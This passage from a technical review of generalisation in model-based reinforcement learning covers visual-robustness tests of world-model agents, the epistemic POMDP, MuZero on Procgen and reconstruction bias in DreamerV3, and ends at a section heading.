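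The colour shift in the table above measures how much a change altered the picture's overall colours. The researchers took the pixels from the 25 starting views, sorted them by brightness in each colour channel, and calculated how far the values had to move, on a scale from 0 to 255, to turn the old distribution into the new one. If agents depended mainly on such overall statistics, bigger shifts would cause bigger losses.

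Across all the altered houses, the rank correlation between colour shift and lost success is 0.73, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. This is mostly because repaints shift colours more and do more harm than other changes. The correlation drops to 0.37 among changes that leave the surfaces alone, and to 0.11 among those that include a repaint. For example, the new surfaces in P0 and P4 shifted the colours almost equally, but success fell by 9 points in one house and 31 in the other.

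A new goal object shifts the colours by about one level and lowers PPO's performance by 36 points. New lighting shifts them by about five levels but has almost no effect on PPO. A new sky also shifts them by about five, yet PPO falls from 0.94 to 0.75, perhaps because the sky tints the rooms, whereas the new lighting mostly makes them brighter or darker. Comparing the two pictures pixel by pixel works better, with a correlation of 0.86 overall and 0.62 without repaints, because it keeps some information about where the change is. Neither measure accounts for what the changed pixels show, and PPO's performance drops more when a few pixels of bed change than when the lighting changes across a whole room.

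### Why the losses don't add up

The losses from changing one property at a time do not add up to the loss from changing everything at once. For PPO, the separate losses from surfaces, lighting, sky, objects and clutter total 94 points, which would leave it with no success, but it lost 64 when everything changed. TD-MPC2 lost 45 points, more than the 34-point sum of its separate losses.

PPO's result is partly a matter of double counting. An episode can fail only once, so if the new bed and the new walls would each have ruined the same episode, adding the two losses counts that failure twice. TD-MPC2's result needs a different explanation, which Srivastava and colleagues don't offer. Perhaps the agent could tell where it was from either the walls or the furniture, so changing one still left it the other, while the full change took away both. Tests that change one property at a time would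 then overstate how robust the agent is.

To find out how an agent will perform in a redecorated house, one therefore has to test it in one, as Stone and colleagues' results with combined distractors also suggested.

### Pushing a block on a recoloured table

The other study, by Maes and colleagues, uses a simpler world called Push-T, where a disc-shaped agent pushes a T-shaped block across a flat canvas until the block covers a green outline. They used it to try out stable-worldmodel, changing the colour, size or shape of one thing at a time.

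They concentrated on three world models, all trained on a fixed set of expert demonstrations without rewards. LeWorldModel (LeWM) and PLDM each learn an encoder and a dynamics model together, while DINO-WM uses a pretrained encoder, DINOv2, and learns only the dynamics model. An image of the desired result specifies the task, and a planner searches for the actions whose predicted latent state is closest to the latent state of that image.

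The planner samples 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds. The agent then carries out all 25 steps of the chosen sequence before it plans again. Because an attempt lasts 50 steps, the agent plans only twice and has one chance to recover from a bad first plan.

These are the success rates, in per cent, after each change:

| What changed | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
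| Colour of the canvas | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Colour of the agent | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Colour of the block | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Colour of the target outline | 14 | 10 | 20 |
| Size of the agent | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Size of the block | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Shape of the agent | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Shape of the block | 12 | 14 | 8 |

Recolouring the canvas hurts LeWM and PLDM the most, as recolouring surfaces did in the houses. Like those surfaces, the canvas fills most of the picture. But the agent can't locate itself from any patch of a single-colour canvas, so lost landmarks can't be the reason here. When Maes and colleagues tested a range of background colours, LeWM did well near the original white and performed better with green than with red, blue or purple. They suggest that green did less harm because the target outline is green, so the model had already been exposed to that colour.

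Only the colour changes affect appearance alone. Changing size or shape also alters the physics, because a larger disc touches the block sooner and a block of another shape turns differently when pushed, so the rows for size and shape are harder to interpret.

### A baseline of 20% or 92%

DINO-WM scores 20% in this table with nothing changed. In the same paper's main comparison it scores 92%, and LeWM and PLDM score 94% and 78% against 50.8% here. The explanation is in the caption to the fuller version of the table, in the appendix. For the main comparison, Maes and colleagues took each start and goal from an expert's demonstration, 25 steps apart. For the tests with changed colours and shapes, they took them from recordings of an agent that moved at random. Nothing looks different in these recordings, and the block moves by the same rules. DINO-WM's score still fell by 72 points, whereas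 a change of colour, size or shape could lower the remaining score by at most 20.

*stable-worldmodel-v1* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), an earlier and shorter paper from the same project, reports the same effect directly for DINO-WM, which scores 94% on expert demonstrations and 12% on random ones. But its table of visual changes compares the scores with the 94%. Recolouring the target outline therefore seems to lower the model's score by 74 points, although the resulting score is no lower than the 20% in the later paper.

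DINO-WM's row of low scores is therefore poor evidence about colour. The scores in the changed environments are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 attempts for each, and with so few, an agent with a true success rate of 20% can easily score between 10% and 30%. Most of DINO-WM's scores are within that range. LeWM's fall from 50.8% to 6% is much too large to be chance.

Why would random recordings be so much harder? Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, trace the problem to the demonstrations. An expert whose disc is far from the block nearly always moves towards it. A model trained on such data can predict the next picture well without using the action at all, because the current picture already gives the action away. In the extreme case, what it learns is

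$$\hat{T}(s' \mid s, a) \approx \int T(s' \mid s, a')\, \pi(a' \mid s)\, da',$$

where $T$ is the true transition function and $\pi$ is the expert's policy. The right-hand side averages over whatever the expert would have done, and the action $a$ that the planner is asking about has dropped out. Such a model predicts much the same future for every candidate, so the planner has little to choose between.

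To test this, Nam and colleagues built tasks that combine familiar positions and familiar movements in unfamiliar ways. In one, Avoid-T, the disc must avoid the block, and a model trained on Push-T does badly. The problem remained when models received the objects' true positions instead of images, so at least part of it lies in the dynamics model rather than the encoder.

### Small errors and bad plans

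We would expect plans to fail when predictions are wrong. Maes and colleagues measured prediction error for LeWM and PLDM in four settings, ordered from most to least like the training data: the expert demonstrations used in training, expert demonstrations held back from training, random recordings, and random recordings with every visual and physical property changed. They ran 256 attempts in each setting.

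The error grew from one setting to the next, but within each setting the errors of successful and failed attempts overlapped almost completely. A large error is a sign that the surroundings are unfamiliar, but it hardly helps predict which plan will fail. Maes and colleagues infer that unfamiliar inputs, not the size of the error, make plans fail. The overlap supports a narrower conclusion, that the average size of the error is the wrong thing to measure, because unfamiliar inputs can make a plan fail only by causing some mistake in the model.

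A planner has to rank its candidate plans correctly. Suppose that two plans would end 1 and 2 centimetres from the goal. If a model predicts 5 and 6 centimetres, the planner chooses the better plan. If another model predicts 1.6 and 1.5, the planner chooses the worse one, even though the second model's errors are much smaller.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, turned this idea into a measurement. They returned the simulator to the same state again and again and played out 300 different action sequences from it. If $p_j$ is the latent state that the model predicts for sequence $j$, and $z_j$ the latent state that the encoder produces from the real outcome, the average squared error over $K$ sequences splits exactly into two parts:

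$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert p_j - z_j\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar p - \bar z\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert (p_j - \bar p) - (z_j - \bar z)\rVert^2,$$

with $\bar p$ and $\bar z$ as the averages. The first part is a mistake that all the candidates share. The second is a mistake about how they differ from one another.

Across four models and four tasks, the mistake shared by all candidates made up most of the error in 14 of the 16 combinations. In six of those 14, correcting only the part that differed between candidates led to better choices than correcting only the shared mistake, even though it left more error behind. A separate test of LeWM on Push-T gave the opposite result, so this isn't a general rule. The shared mistake can also matter because it may shift all the candidates towards or past the goal.

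For LeWM on Push-T, the model's ranking of the candidates correlated at only 0.19 with their real distance from the goal. When Min and colleagues replaced the predicted outcomes with encodings of the real ones, the correlation rose to 0.63. The encoder had kept much of the information the planner needed, but the dynamics model had lost it, even though no colours had changed.

They also report an extreme case, in which LeWM was trained without the term that keeps its latent states spread out. Prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, but success fell on every task. The encoder had begun to give nearly the same latent state for every picture, which made the states easy to predict but useless for planning.

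### Are model-based agents more fragile?

The opposite seems to be true in the houses. Srivastava and colleagues compared how much of its success in the training house each type of agent kept after every change except clutter, counting only runs that had learned the training house. DreamerV3 kept 33.5 percentage points more than PPO, and TD-MPC2 kept 22.4 points more. Both differences remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

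The world model may not deserve the credit, because the two model-based agents also received smaller pictures than PPO and had information about earlier frames, while PPO worked from a single frame. Memory alone could help an agent find its way around a repainted house. Only two pairs among the eight agent types differ in a single respect, and both are pairs of PPO agents.

The choice of encoder made a bigger difference than the choice of learner. DINOv2 raised the share of success that PPO kept by 40.4 points and the share that TD-MPC2 kept by 29.8. Switching from PPO to TD-MPC2 added 22.4 points when each learned its own encoder and 11.7 when both used DINOv2, but the 11.7-point gain isn't statistically significant after the correction. When only surfaces, lighting and sky changed, a similar gap of 11.3 points was still significant after the correction, but the researchers chose that set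 of tests after seeing the agent's results. Under the full change, PPO with DINOv2 scored 0.66, while TD-MPC2 with its own encoder scored 0.54. Not every frozen encoder helped, since PPO with MAE did slightly worse than plain PPO.

Maes and colleagues ran no model-free agent on the changed versions of Push-T, so their results can't show whether one would have done better. Their main comparison includes a model-free policy that imitates the expert, which scored 75%, just below PLDM, but only on expert demonstrations with nothing changed. LeWM's collapse on a recoloured canvas does show that a world model can be very fragile. DreamerV3 was fragile too in a driving task, where Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that it lost 79% of its return under weak visual changes and 87% under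 strong ones. That result doesn't show that a model-free agent would have done better either.

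## Too little variety in training

Each agent in Srivastava and colleagues' study trained in one house. If the only blue wall in that house is beside the bedroom doorway, "turn left at the blue wall" and "turn left at the doorway" fit the agent's experience equally well. As with the coordinate and obstacle rules, more training in the same house doesn't provide evidence for one rule over the other, so only the agent's inductive bias determines which one it learns.

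The blue-wall rule would fail in a second house with a white wall beside the doorway. How many houses it takes to rule out all such rules depends on how much the houses vary. As a rough illustration, if 1,000 accidental details mark the turn in the first house, and each has an even chance of marking it in any other house, about one is left after ten more houses. After twenty, the chance that any are left is about one in a thousand. Real details are less random. If almost every bedroom has a carpet, "head for the carpet" survives hundreds of houses, though it also works in most new ones.

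However many houses an agent trains in, it can succeed by memorising the route through each one and recognising the house by its wallpaper. This rule works perfectly in training but is useless in any other house. Adding training houses makes the rule harder to learn, but whether a network then learns the doorway rule instead again depends on its inductive bias.

Researchers can strengthen that bias on purpose. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports an experiment on four Procgen games in which PPO agents trained on 500 levels, some agents with an added penalty on the policy network's complexity. On unseen levels, the penalised agents scored higher than the others in three games and learned faster in the fourth.

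### The epistemic POMDP

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) describes a hypothetical robot that feeds the otters in a zoo. It trains in several zoos and then has to find the otters in a new one. It can look through the windows of all the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map. With practice it reads every training map perfectly, so training favours the map, which works 100% of the time in those zoos.

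Suppose the robot reads only 80% of new maps correctly. It then finds the otters 80% of the time, while peeking would find them 95% of the time. A better strategy is to follow the map and start peeking if the otters aren't there. If a wrong turn does no lasting harm, this succeeds in 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 99% of new zoos. But in the training zoos the map never fails, so the robot scores 100% with or without the fallback, and training doesn't reward it for learning the fallback.

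The map shows exactly where the otters are, so in the ordinary sense the robot can observe everything it needs, but it doesn't know how to read every map. Ghosh and colleagues treat this ignorance as a hidden part of the state, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. They call it "epistemic" because it is partially observable only due to the agent's lack of knowledge.

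The construction starts from a prior $P(M)$, a probability for each way the world might work. Here $M$ is a complete hypothesis that covers every zoo, including the ones the robot has never visited. The training data $D$ rule out some hypotheses and leave a posterior $P(M \mid D)$ over the rest. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP begins with a random draw of $M$ from this posterior. The full state is the pair $(M, s)$, but the agent observes only $s$, and $M$ stays the same until the episode ends:

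$$T^{\text{po}}\big((M', s') \mid (M, s), a\big) = \mathbf{1}[M' = M]\; T_M(s' \mid s, a), \qquad r^{\text{po}}\big((M, s), a\big) = r_M(s, a).$$

If nature really did draw the true environment from the prior, then the expected test return of a policy $\pi$ equals its return in the epistemic POMDP:

$$J_{M^{\text{po}}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M)}\big[J_M(\pi) \mid D\big].$$

The proof takes two lines, since both sides average over the same posterior. The proposition lets researchers apply what they already know about POMDPs to generalisation, even in tasks where the agent observes the full state. For example, the best policy for a POMDP generally needs memory, and the best policy without memory may have to choose some actions at random. The proposition's weakness is that it relies on a prior, and nobody has a correct one for houses or zoos.

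Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a guessing game. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must pick one of ten labels. A correct guess ends the episode, while a wrong one loses the agent a point and it has to guess again, up to 20 times. After training on 10,000 pictures, DQN, a standard model-free agent, either labeled a new picture correctly on its first guess or repeated the same wrong label until the episode ended. Two variants did equally well in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least likely.

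Suppose an agent's first guess is right on 90% of new pictures. If it keeps repeating its wrong guesses, it loses 20 points on each of the other 10%, an average of 2 points per picture. Working down the list instead loses it at most 9 points on each of those pictures, which lowers the average to at most 0.9.

An agent without memory can't keep track of such a list. If early and late mistakes count equally, its best policy is to guess each label $a$ for picture $x$ with probability

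$$\pi^*(a \mid x) \propto \sqrt{p(a \mid x, D)}.$$

For example, an agent that assigns a 64% probability to a picture being a shirt and 36% to it being a coat should guess "shirt" 57% of the time, which leads to about one wrong guess on average. An agent that remembers its last guess averages 0.36 wrong guesses, and one that always guesses "shirt" averages 7.2.

Something similar may explain an odd result on Procgen. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) tested PPO agents on unseen levels twice, once with each action drawn at random from the policy's probabilities and once with the most probable action always taken. In the game Miner, the same agents scored 5.93 with random draws and 0.60 without, while choosing actions entirely at random scored 1.17. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes the most probable action repeats a failing sequence that random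 draws would break, but did not isolate the cause. In Fruitbot, always taking the most probable action worked better. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that adding the same randomness everywhere can fail badly, because an agent should act at random only where it is unsure.

### Planning in a single model

DQN has no world model, but a planner that uses one can fail in the same way. Many different dynamics models can fit the training data. An ordinary planner uses one of them and plans as if it were certain to be correct in every environment.

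If a robot has learned the coordinate rule and a wardrobe stands in a new place, its model predicts open floor there, so the robot plans to roll forward and hits the wardrobe. Planning again at the next step may not free it, because its position hasn't changed and the model can predict open floor again. A latent state with memory could record the collision, but the model hasn't learned from its training what an unexpected collision implies. Practice in imagined rollouts wouldn't help either, since the model never generates a collision at that spot.

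Picking the most probable model can also be a mistake. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with a small example, adapted here to the house. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that a dark patch on the floor is a rug and 1% sure that it is a stairwell. Crossing a rug earns 1 point, falling down a stairwell loses 200, and staying put earns nothing. In the most probable model the patch is a rug, so the planner crosses. Its average return is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01. A robot that tosses a coin between crossing and staying loses half as much on average, although crossing is the best action in 99% of the possible houses.

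### Training on several guesses at once

Ghosh and colleagues propose a remedy, LEEP, that trains four PPO policies together. Each policy trains on its own random resample of the training levels, which stands in for one hypothesis from the posterior. A penalty keeps the four close to a combined policy, which gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. An action therefore remains available even if only one policy gives it a high probability.

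The experiments used four Procgen games with large generalisation gaps, with 200 training levels for each. On unseen levels, LEEP clearly beat PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's score in new mazes fell during training until it was worse than that of the random policy it started from, and LEEP avoided this. Using four policies without the penalty also improved on PPO, but by less than LEEP did.

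LEEP has no world model. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to an agent that has one. The agent, NEUBAY, learns an ensemble of models from a fixed dataset and trains one policy, with memory, across all of them. The paper illustrates the principle with two slot machines and data from only the first, which pays out half the time. The models' predictions differ about ten times as much for the second machine as for the first. A cautious agent that avoids actions on which the predictions differ never plays the second machine. An agent trained on the whole ensemble tries it briefly and then stays with whichever machine is better. It loses little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

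NEUBAY roughly matched the leading cautious methods on 33 standard datasets and set new records on seven. But in these tests the agent acted in the environment that its data came from. The tests show that an ensemble can cope with gaps in the data, which is a different problem from coping with a repainted wall or a new layout. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) takes the same view as NEUBAY of planning with learned models.

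### When a general policy is hard to find

Even unlimited variety may not be enough. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) asked how similar environments must be for an algorithm to efficiently find one policy that works well across them.

They measure similarity step by step. For any state and action, the rewards in two environments differ by at most $\xi_r$, and the probabilities of the next state differ by at most $\xi_{tr}$ (in total variation distance). Over an episode of $H$ steps, a known result called the simulation lemma then limits how much the value of any policy can change:

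$$|V_{M_1}(\pi) - V_{M_2}(\pi)| \le H\,(\xi_r + \xi_{tr}).$$

The total reward for an episode here lies between 0 and 1. If an episode has 50 steps and the environments differ only in their rewards, by at most 0.001 per step, no policy's total reward can change by more than 0.05 between environments. A policy that is good in one environment is then good in all. If the rewards differ by 0.02 per step, the limit rises to 1, so the total reward could change by any amount within its range.

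Malik and colleagues prove that at this second scale the problem can become intractable, even under very favourable assumptions. Each environment is easy to solve on its own, with a linear policy, and a single policy is optimal from the starting state in all of them. The algorithm can sample environments for free and test any action in any state. Still, there are families of environments in which every algorithm needs at least on the order of

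$$\min\{|A|^H,\ 2^d\}$$

tests to have an even chance of finding a policy within 0.25 of the best linear one. Here $|A|$ is the number of actions and $d$ the number of features that describe a state and action. With three actions and 50 steps, $|A|^H$ is about $7 \times 10^{23}$.

In the proof, the environments are trees in which every sequence of actions leads somewhere different, and small differences in reward make it hard to find the path that works in all of them. The result also holds if the rewards are identical and only the transitions differ. It extends to encoders, since an encoder that makes generalisation easy may exist but be impractical to learn. This is a worst case because exploring one path in these trees reveals nothing about the others, whereas in most houses a robot that explores one hallway learns something about the next.

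They also show that an algorithm can build a good policy one step at a time if the environments share a policy that is near-optimal from every state, not only from the start. The algorithm tries each action in a sample of environments, averages the best return still available afterwards, and keeps the action with the highest average. If the shared policy is near-optimal only from the start, those averages can mislead, because each environment may have its own best way to continue and no single policy can follow them all.

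The theorem also requires every environment to have the same deterministic transitions, so it does not cover changes such as a moved wardrobe or a polished floor. Malik and colleagues call this a toy setting. They expect the exact condition for efficient generalisation to lie between the two conditions they studied.

### MuZero on Procgen

In the main experiment on training variety in model-based agents, Anand and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on all 16 Procgen games. They used 500 levels at the hard setting and 30 million frames per game, then tested the agents on unseen levels without further training.

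For comparison, the researchers built a model-free agent with the same code, network and replay of old data as MuZero. It did no planning and used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly. A second version also learned a model but did not plan with it. The researchers also added three kinds of self-supervised loss to MuZero, which are computed from observations rather than rewards. The reconstruction loss trains the model to reproduce the image accurately. The contrastive loss trains it to pick out the encoding of the true future image from a set of wrong ones, and the self-predictive loss trains it to predict that encoding directly.

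The scores are averages over the 16 games, from three to five runs per agent. A score of 0 is roughly what an agent achieves after training without seeing the screen, and 1 is a fixed reference maximum for each game. Agents can sometimes exceed 1, as MuZero did when it scored 1.19 on the training levels of StarPilot.

| Agent | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
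| Q-learning with a model | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Q-learning with a model and reconstruction | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| MuZero with contrastive loss | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| MuZero with self-predictive loss | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.15 |

Learning a model raised the Q-learning agent's score on new levels by 0.09, and MuZero's planning added another 0.05. With reconstruction, the agent that didn't plan scored 0.54, higher than MuZero without reconstruction. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning to predict, which improves the latent state, rather than from planning with the predictions.

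Plain MuZero also has the largest gap in the table. It scored higher than Q-learning on new levels because it had learned the games better, but it lost more of its score between the training levels and the new ones.

These were record results at the time. PPO scored 0.22 on new levels after 200 million frames, the usual amount of training at this setting, and the best specialised model-free method scored 0.485. But the Q-learning agent, at 0.36, also beat PPO with far less data, so part of MuZero's lead must come from something other than its model.

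MuZero beat Q-learning in 14 games, tied in Heist and lost in Fruitbot, where it scored 0.31 to Q-learning's 0.69. Anand and colleagues attribute such losses to errors that build up when the agent plans with a poor model, and reconstruction did raise MuZero's Fruitbot score to 0.57. The averages across games also obscure two failures on new levels, both in games where the agent must find its way through a maze. In Maze, MuZero scored 0.58 on training levels and −0.25 on new ones, and in Heist its score fell from 0.13 to −0.17. Neither the contrastive nor the self-predictive loss raised the score on new levels above zero in either game.

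### From ten levels to unlimited levels

Anand and colleagues then varied the number of training levels. These are the scores on new levels, with plain MuZero's training score for comparison:

| Training levels | MuZero, training | MuZero | With reconstruction | With contrastive loss | With self-predictive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
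| 500 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

MuZero's training score barely changes from row to row, so it doesn't predict how well the agent will do in new levels. After training on 10 levels, the agent is nearly useless in new ones, and after training on unlimited levels, the gap between its training and test scores almost disappears. Most rows other than the one for 500 levels come from a single run, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

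Self-supervision added at most 0.06 with 10 levels and up to 0.18 with 100. With very few levels, a model can presumably memorise what the next image looks like as well as which action earns reward. A richer training signal helps the agent learn more from the available variety but doesn't replace it.

To find out what plain MuZero's latent states contained, Anand and colleagues trained a separate network to redraw the screen from them, without letting this training change the states. They compared the drawings with those of the agent that had learned to reconstruct images throughout its training. In Chaser, plain MuZero's latent state contained the player's precise position at the current step, but its predictions of later steps did not. The agent trained with reconstruction could still predict the player's position several steps ahead.

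They conclude that rewards alone may not be enough to learn even the parts of an environment that matter for the task. The scores support this in Climber, the other game they examined, where reconstruction raised the result on new levels from 0.42 to 0.76. The clearer predictions brought no gain in Chaser, where both agents scored 0.24. The contrastive loss raised the Chaser score to 0.89 on both new and training levels, so the improvement came from learning the game properly and had little to do with transfer.

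### Newer scores on Procgen

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports that DreamerV3, a newer model-based agent than MuZero, scored 66.0 on Procgen after 50 million steps. PPG, a strong model-free agent, scored 64.9, and PPO scored 42.8. These scores measure how well each agent learns the games, not how much its performance drops outside a fixed set of training levels.

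Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, did test that transfer. They trained a diffusion model, which generates each new image by gradually removing noise, on a million recorded steps from 200 levels of each of seven games. Their agents practised only inside this world model. In one version the starting points and lengths of the imagined episodes were random. In another, a curriculum favoured those in which the agent had recently done better than it expected, a sign that it still had something to learn. The model-free agents learned from the same recordings. These are the average returns on unseen levels:

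| Game | Best model-free agent | World model, random practice | World model, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

With random practice, the world model did about as well as the best model-free agent in each game, so nearly all of the advantage comes from the curriculum. Because the curriculum adds no new levels to the data, it must help the agent make better use of the 200 it has.

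The Heist result is 38% higher than that of the best model-free agent, but none of the agents in that row seems to do better than chance. Keshari measured an average return of 3.15 for random button-pressing in Heist, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different test procedures. In CoinRun and Miner, the world model with the curriculum scored well above random play, which earned 3.28 and 1.17.

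### Sample efficiency and generalisation

Anand and colleagues found that adding the contrastive loss to MuZero improved both sample efficiency and generalisation, at least when there were enough levels to learn from. With the loss, MuZero matched the plain version's final score on new levels after 10 million frames, a third of the data, and went on to a higher score. Learning faster did not make the agent generalise worse, as it might have if the agent had settled on the first cue that predicted a reward.

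Training for more steps doesn't make up for having too few contexts. Thirty million frames spread over 500 levels give the agent 60,000 frames per level. Spread over 10 levels, they give it 3 million per level, but the extra frames teach it more about the same ten levels. In the game Heist, Keshari extended PPO's training from 8 to 25 million steps, with more copies of the game running in parallel. The return on training levels rose from 4.42 to 6.94, while the return on new levels stayed about the same as that of random play (2.88 before and 3.00 after).

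People may suspect that sample efficiency conflicts with generalisation partly because researchers usually measure sample efficiency in the environment where the agent trained. The blue-wall rule gets a perfect score there, so an agent that finds it quickly looks very efficient. This test doesn't measure generalisation, so it can't show whether fast learners generalise worse. A useful method can also look pointless on it, as self-supervision nearly did with 10 levels.

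*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* measures generalisation and sample efficiency separately. Agents train on a fixed set of levels only in the test of generalisation. In the test of sample efficiency, they train and are tested on the full range of levels, so memorising a few helps little.

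## World models trained to reconstruct the image

Training MuZero to reconstruct the screen raised its scores on new Procgen levels, and DreamerV3, which reconstructs every image it trains on, lost less performance than PPO in repainted houses. But the model has to reconstruct the whole image, including parts irrelevant to the task. If those parts keep changing, the model can represent them at the expense of what the agent needs.

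### DreamerV3's loss, term by term

DreamerV3's latent state has two parts. One is a memory $h_t$, which a network computes from the previous latent state and action. The other, $z_t$, describes the current moment. The encoder infers $z_t$ from the memory and the new image $x_t$, which gives a set of probabilities $q_t = q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$. The dynamics model has to predict $z_t$ from the memory alone, which gives $p_t = p(z_t \mid h_t)$. At every time step, Hafner and colleagues train the world model to minimise

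$$-\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q_t)\,\|\,p_t]\big) + 0.1\,\max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[q_t\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p_t)]\big).$$

The image term, with $x_t$, grows with the difference between the real image and the decoder's reconstruction of it from the latent state. The reward term, with $r_t$, grows with the error in the predicted reward, and the continuation term, with $c_t$, with the error in predicting whether the episode continues.

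KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the inferred state differs from the predicted one. It is roughly the amount of information in the new image that the dynamics model failed to predict. The symbol sg marks the side that training holds fixed. One term fixes the inferred state and trains the dynamics model to predict it better. The other, which has a tenth of the weight, fixes the prediction and trains the encoder to produce states that are easier to predict. A divergence below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) carries no extra penalty. Without that allowance, the encoder could make its states very easy to predict by leaving almost everything out of them.

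DreamerV3 uses the same weight on the encoder's part of this penalty in every environment, whereas earlier world models needed a different weight for each kind. Scenes full of unneeded detail required a large weight to push the encoder towards simple states, and games in which a single pixel can matter required a small one.

Dropping the image term to keep scenery out of the latent state would probably hurt performance. Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 on 14 tasks while stopping either the image errors or the reward and value errors from shaping the latent state, and performance depended mainly on the image errors. Rewards are often too rare to teach an encoder much, as when a robot earns a point only when it reaches the bed.

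### How the background outweighs the object

Suppose the robot's camera takes 64-by-64-pixel images, and the bed at the far end of the room covers a 6-by-6 patch, or 36 of the 4,096 pixels. The other 4,060 pixels, which show wallpaper and floor, contribute about 113 times as many terms to the reconstruction error.

The image term amounts to a sum of squared errors over the pixels. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the decoder draws the wallpaper slightly blurred, with an average squared error of 0.01. Over the whole background, this adds about 41 to the loss. Leaving out the bed, with a squared error of 0.5 at each of its pixels, adds only 18. Halving the wallpaper's squared error lowers the loss by about 20, so a model with capacity for only one of these improvements lowers its loss more by sharpening the wallpaper than by drawing the bed.

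In *STARWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) use the term "reconstruction bias" to mean that the training signal from something in the image grows with the area it covers, whether or not it matters for what happens next.

The bias does little harm if the scenery is always the same, because the decoder can store the scenery in its own weights and the latent state doesn't have to encode it. But if a television with a changing picture fills half the image, the latent state has to encode what is on the screen, because the decoder can't get that information anywhere else.

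The divergence terms discourage the model from storing some irrelevant details. If the television shows an unrelated picture at every step, the dynamics model can't predict the next one, so storing each new picture adds to the penalty. Storing a programme that the model has learned to predict adds almost nothing. The loss therefore most strongly encourages the model to store scenery that is both large in the image and predictable.

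### What the latent state keeps

Zhang and colleagues built a small test environment, NoisyShape, to find out what ends up in the latent state. Each image shows one shape on a background. Two of the agent's four actions step the colour forwards or backwards through red, green, blue and black, and the other two grow or shrink the shape. Growing a shape that is already at its largest turns it into the next one in the cycle (circle, triangle, square, pentagon) at its smallest size. The shape's position is random at every step, so its current position doesn't help predict anything later.

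After training DreamerV3 on this, the researchers froze it and trained probes, small separate networks that try to read an attribute from the latent state. They probed once immediately after the encoder had processed an image and once after 15 imagined steps with no further images. These are DreamerV3's results as more irrelevant detail comes in:

| What varies besides the attributes | Shape, at once | Shape, after 15 steps | Size, after 15 steps |
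|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Position | 99.9% | 67.6% | 92.5% |
| Position, with random video frames behind | 69.4% | 29.0% | 87.5% |
| Position, with continuous video behind | 78.0% | 27.0% | 81.3% |
| *Guessing* | *25%* | *25%* | *33%* |

With a plain background and a random position, the encoder still captures the shape almost perfectly. The latent state gradually loses information about the shape only during the imagined steps, so the problem is how the dynamics model updates that state. With video behind the shape, much of the information is missing before the imagined steps begin.

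DreamerV3 stores the shape's position precisely, even though the task doesn't need it. On the plain background, a probe can locate the shape to within about 3 pixels, while always guessing the centre would be off by about 17. This happens because of the image term, since drawing the shape in the wrong place produces errors both where it should be and where it shouldn't. Confusing a square with a pentagon produces errors only around the edges, which may be why shape is retained less accurately than colour. After 15 imagined steps among random video frames, colour can still be recovered with 99.7% accuracy.

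In another version, the background is drawn from a pool of 20 pictures, and a probe identifies the current picture 82% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing. In a version with one large and one small object, DreamerV3 identifies the small object's shape only 40% of the time, even with no delay. We would expect this if area determines what the model stores.

NoisyShape is an extreme case because its rewards are random noise. Nothing in the training data marks the shape as more important than the scenery, so the test isolates what the model stores because of the image and divergence terms alone.

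### A background that is predictable and useless

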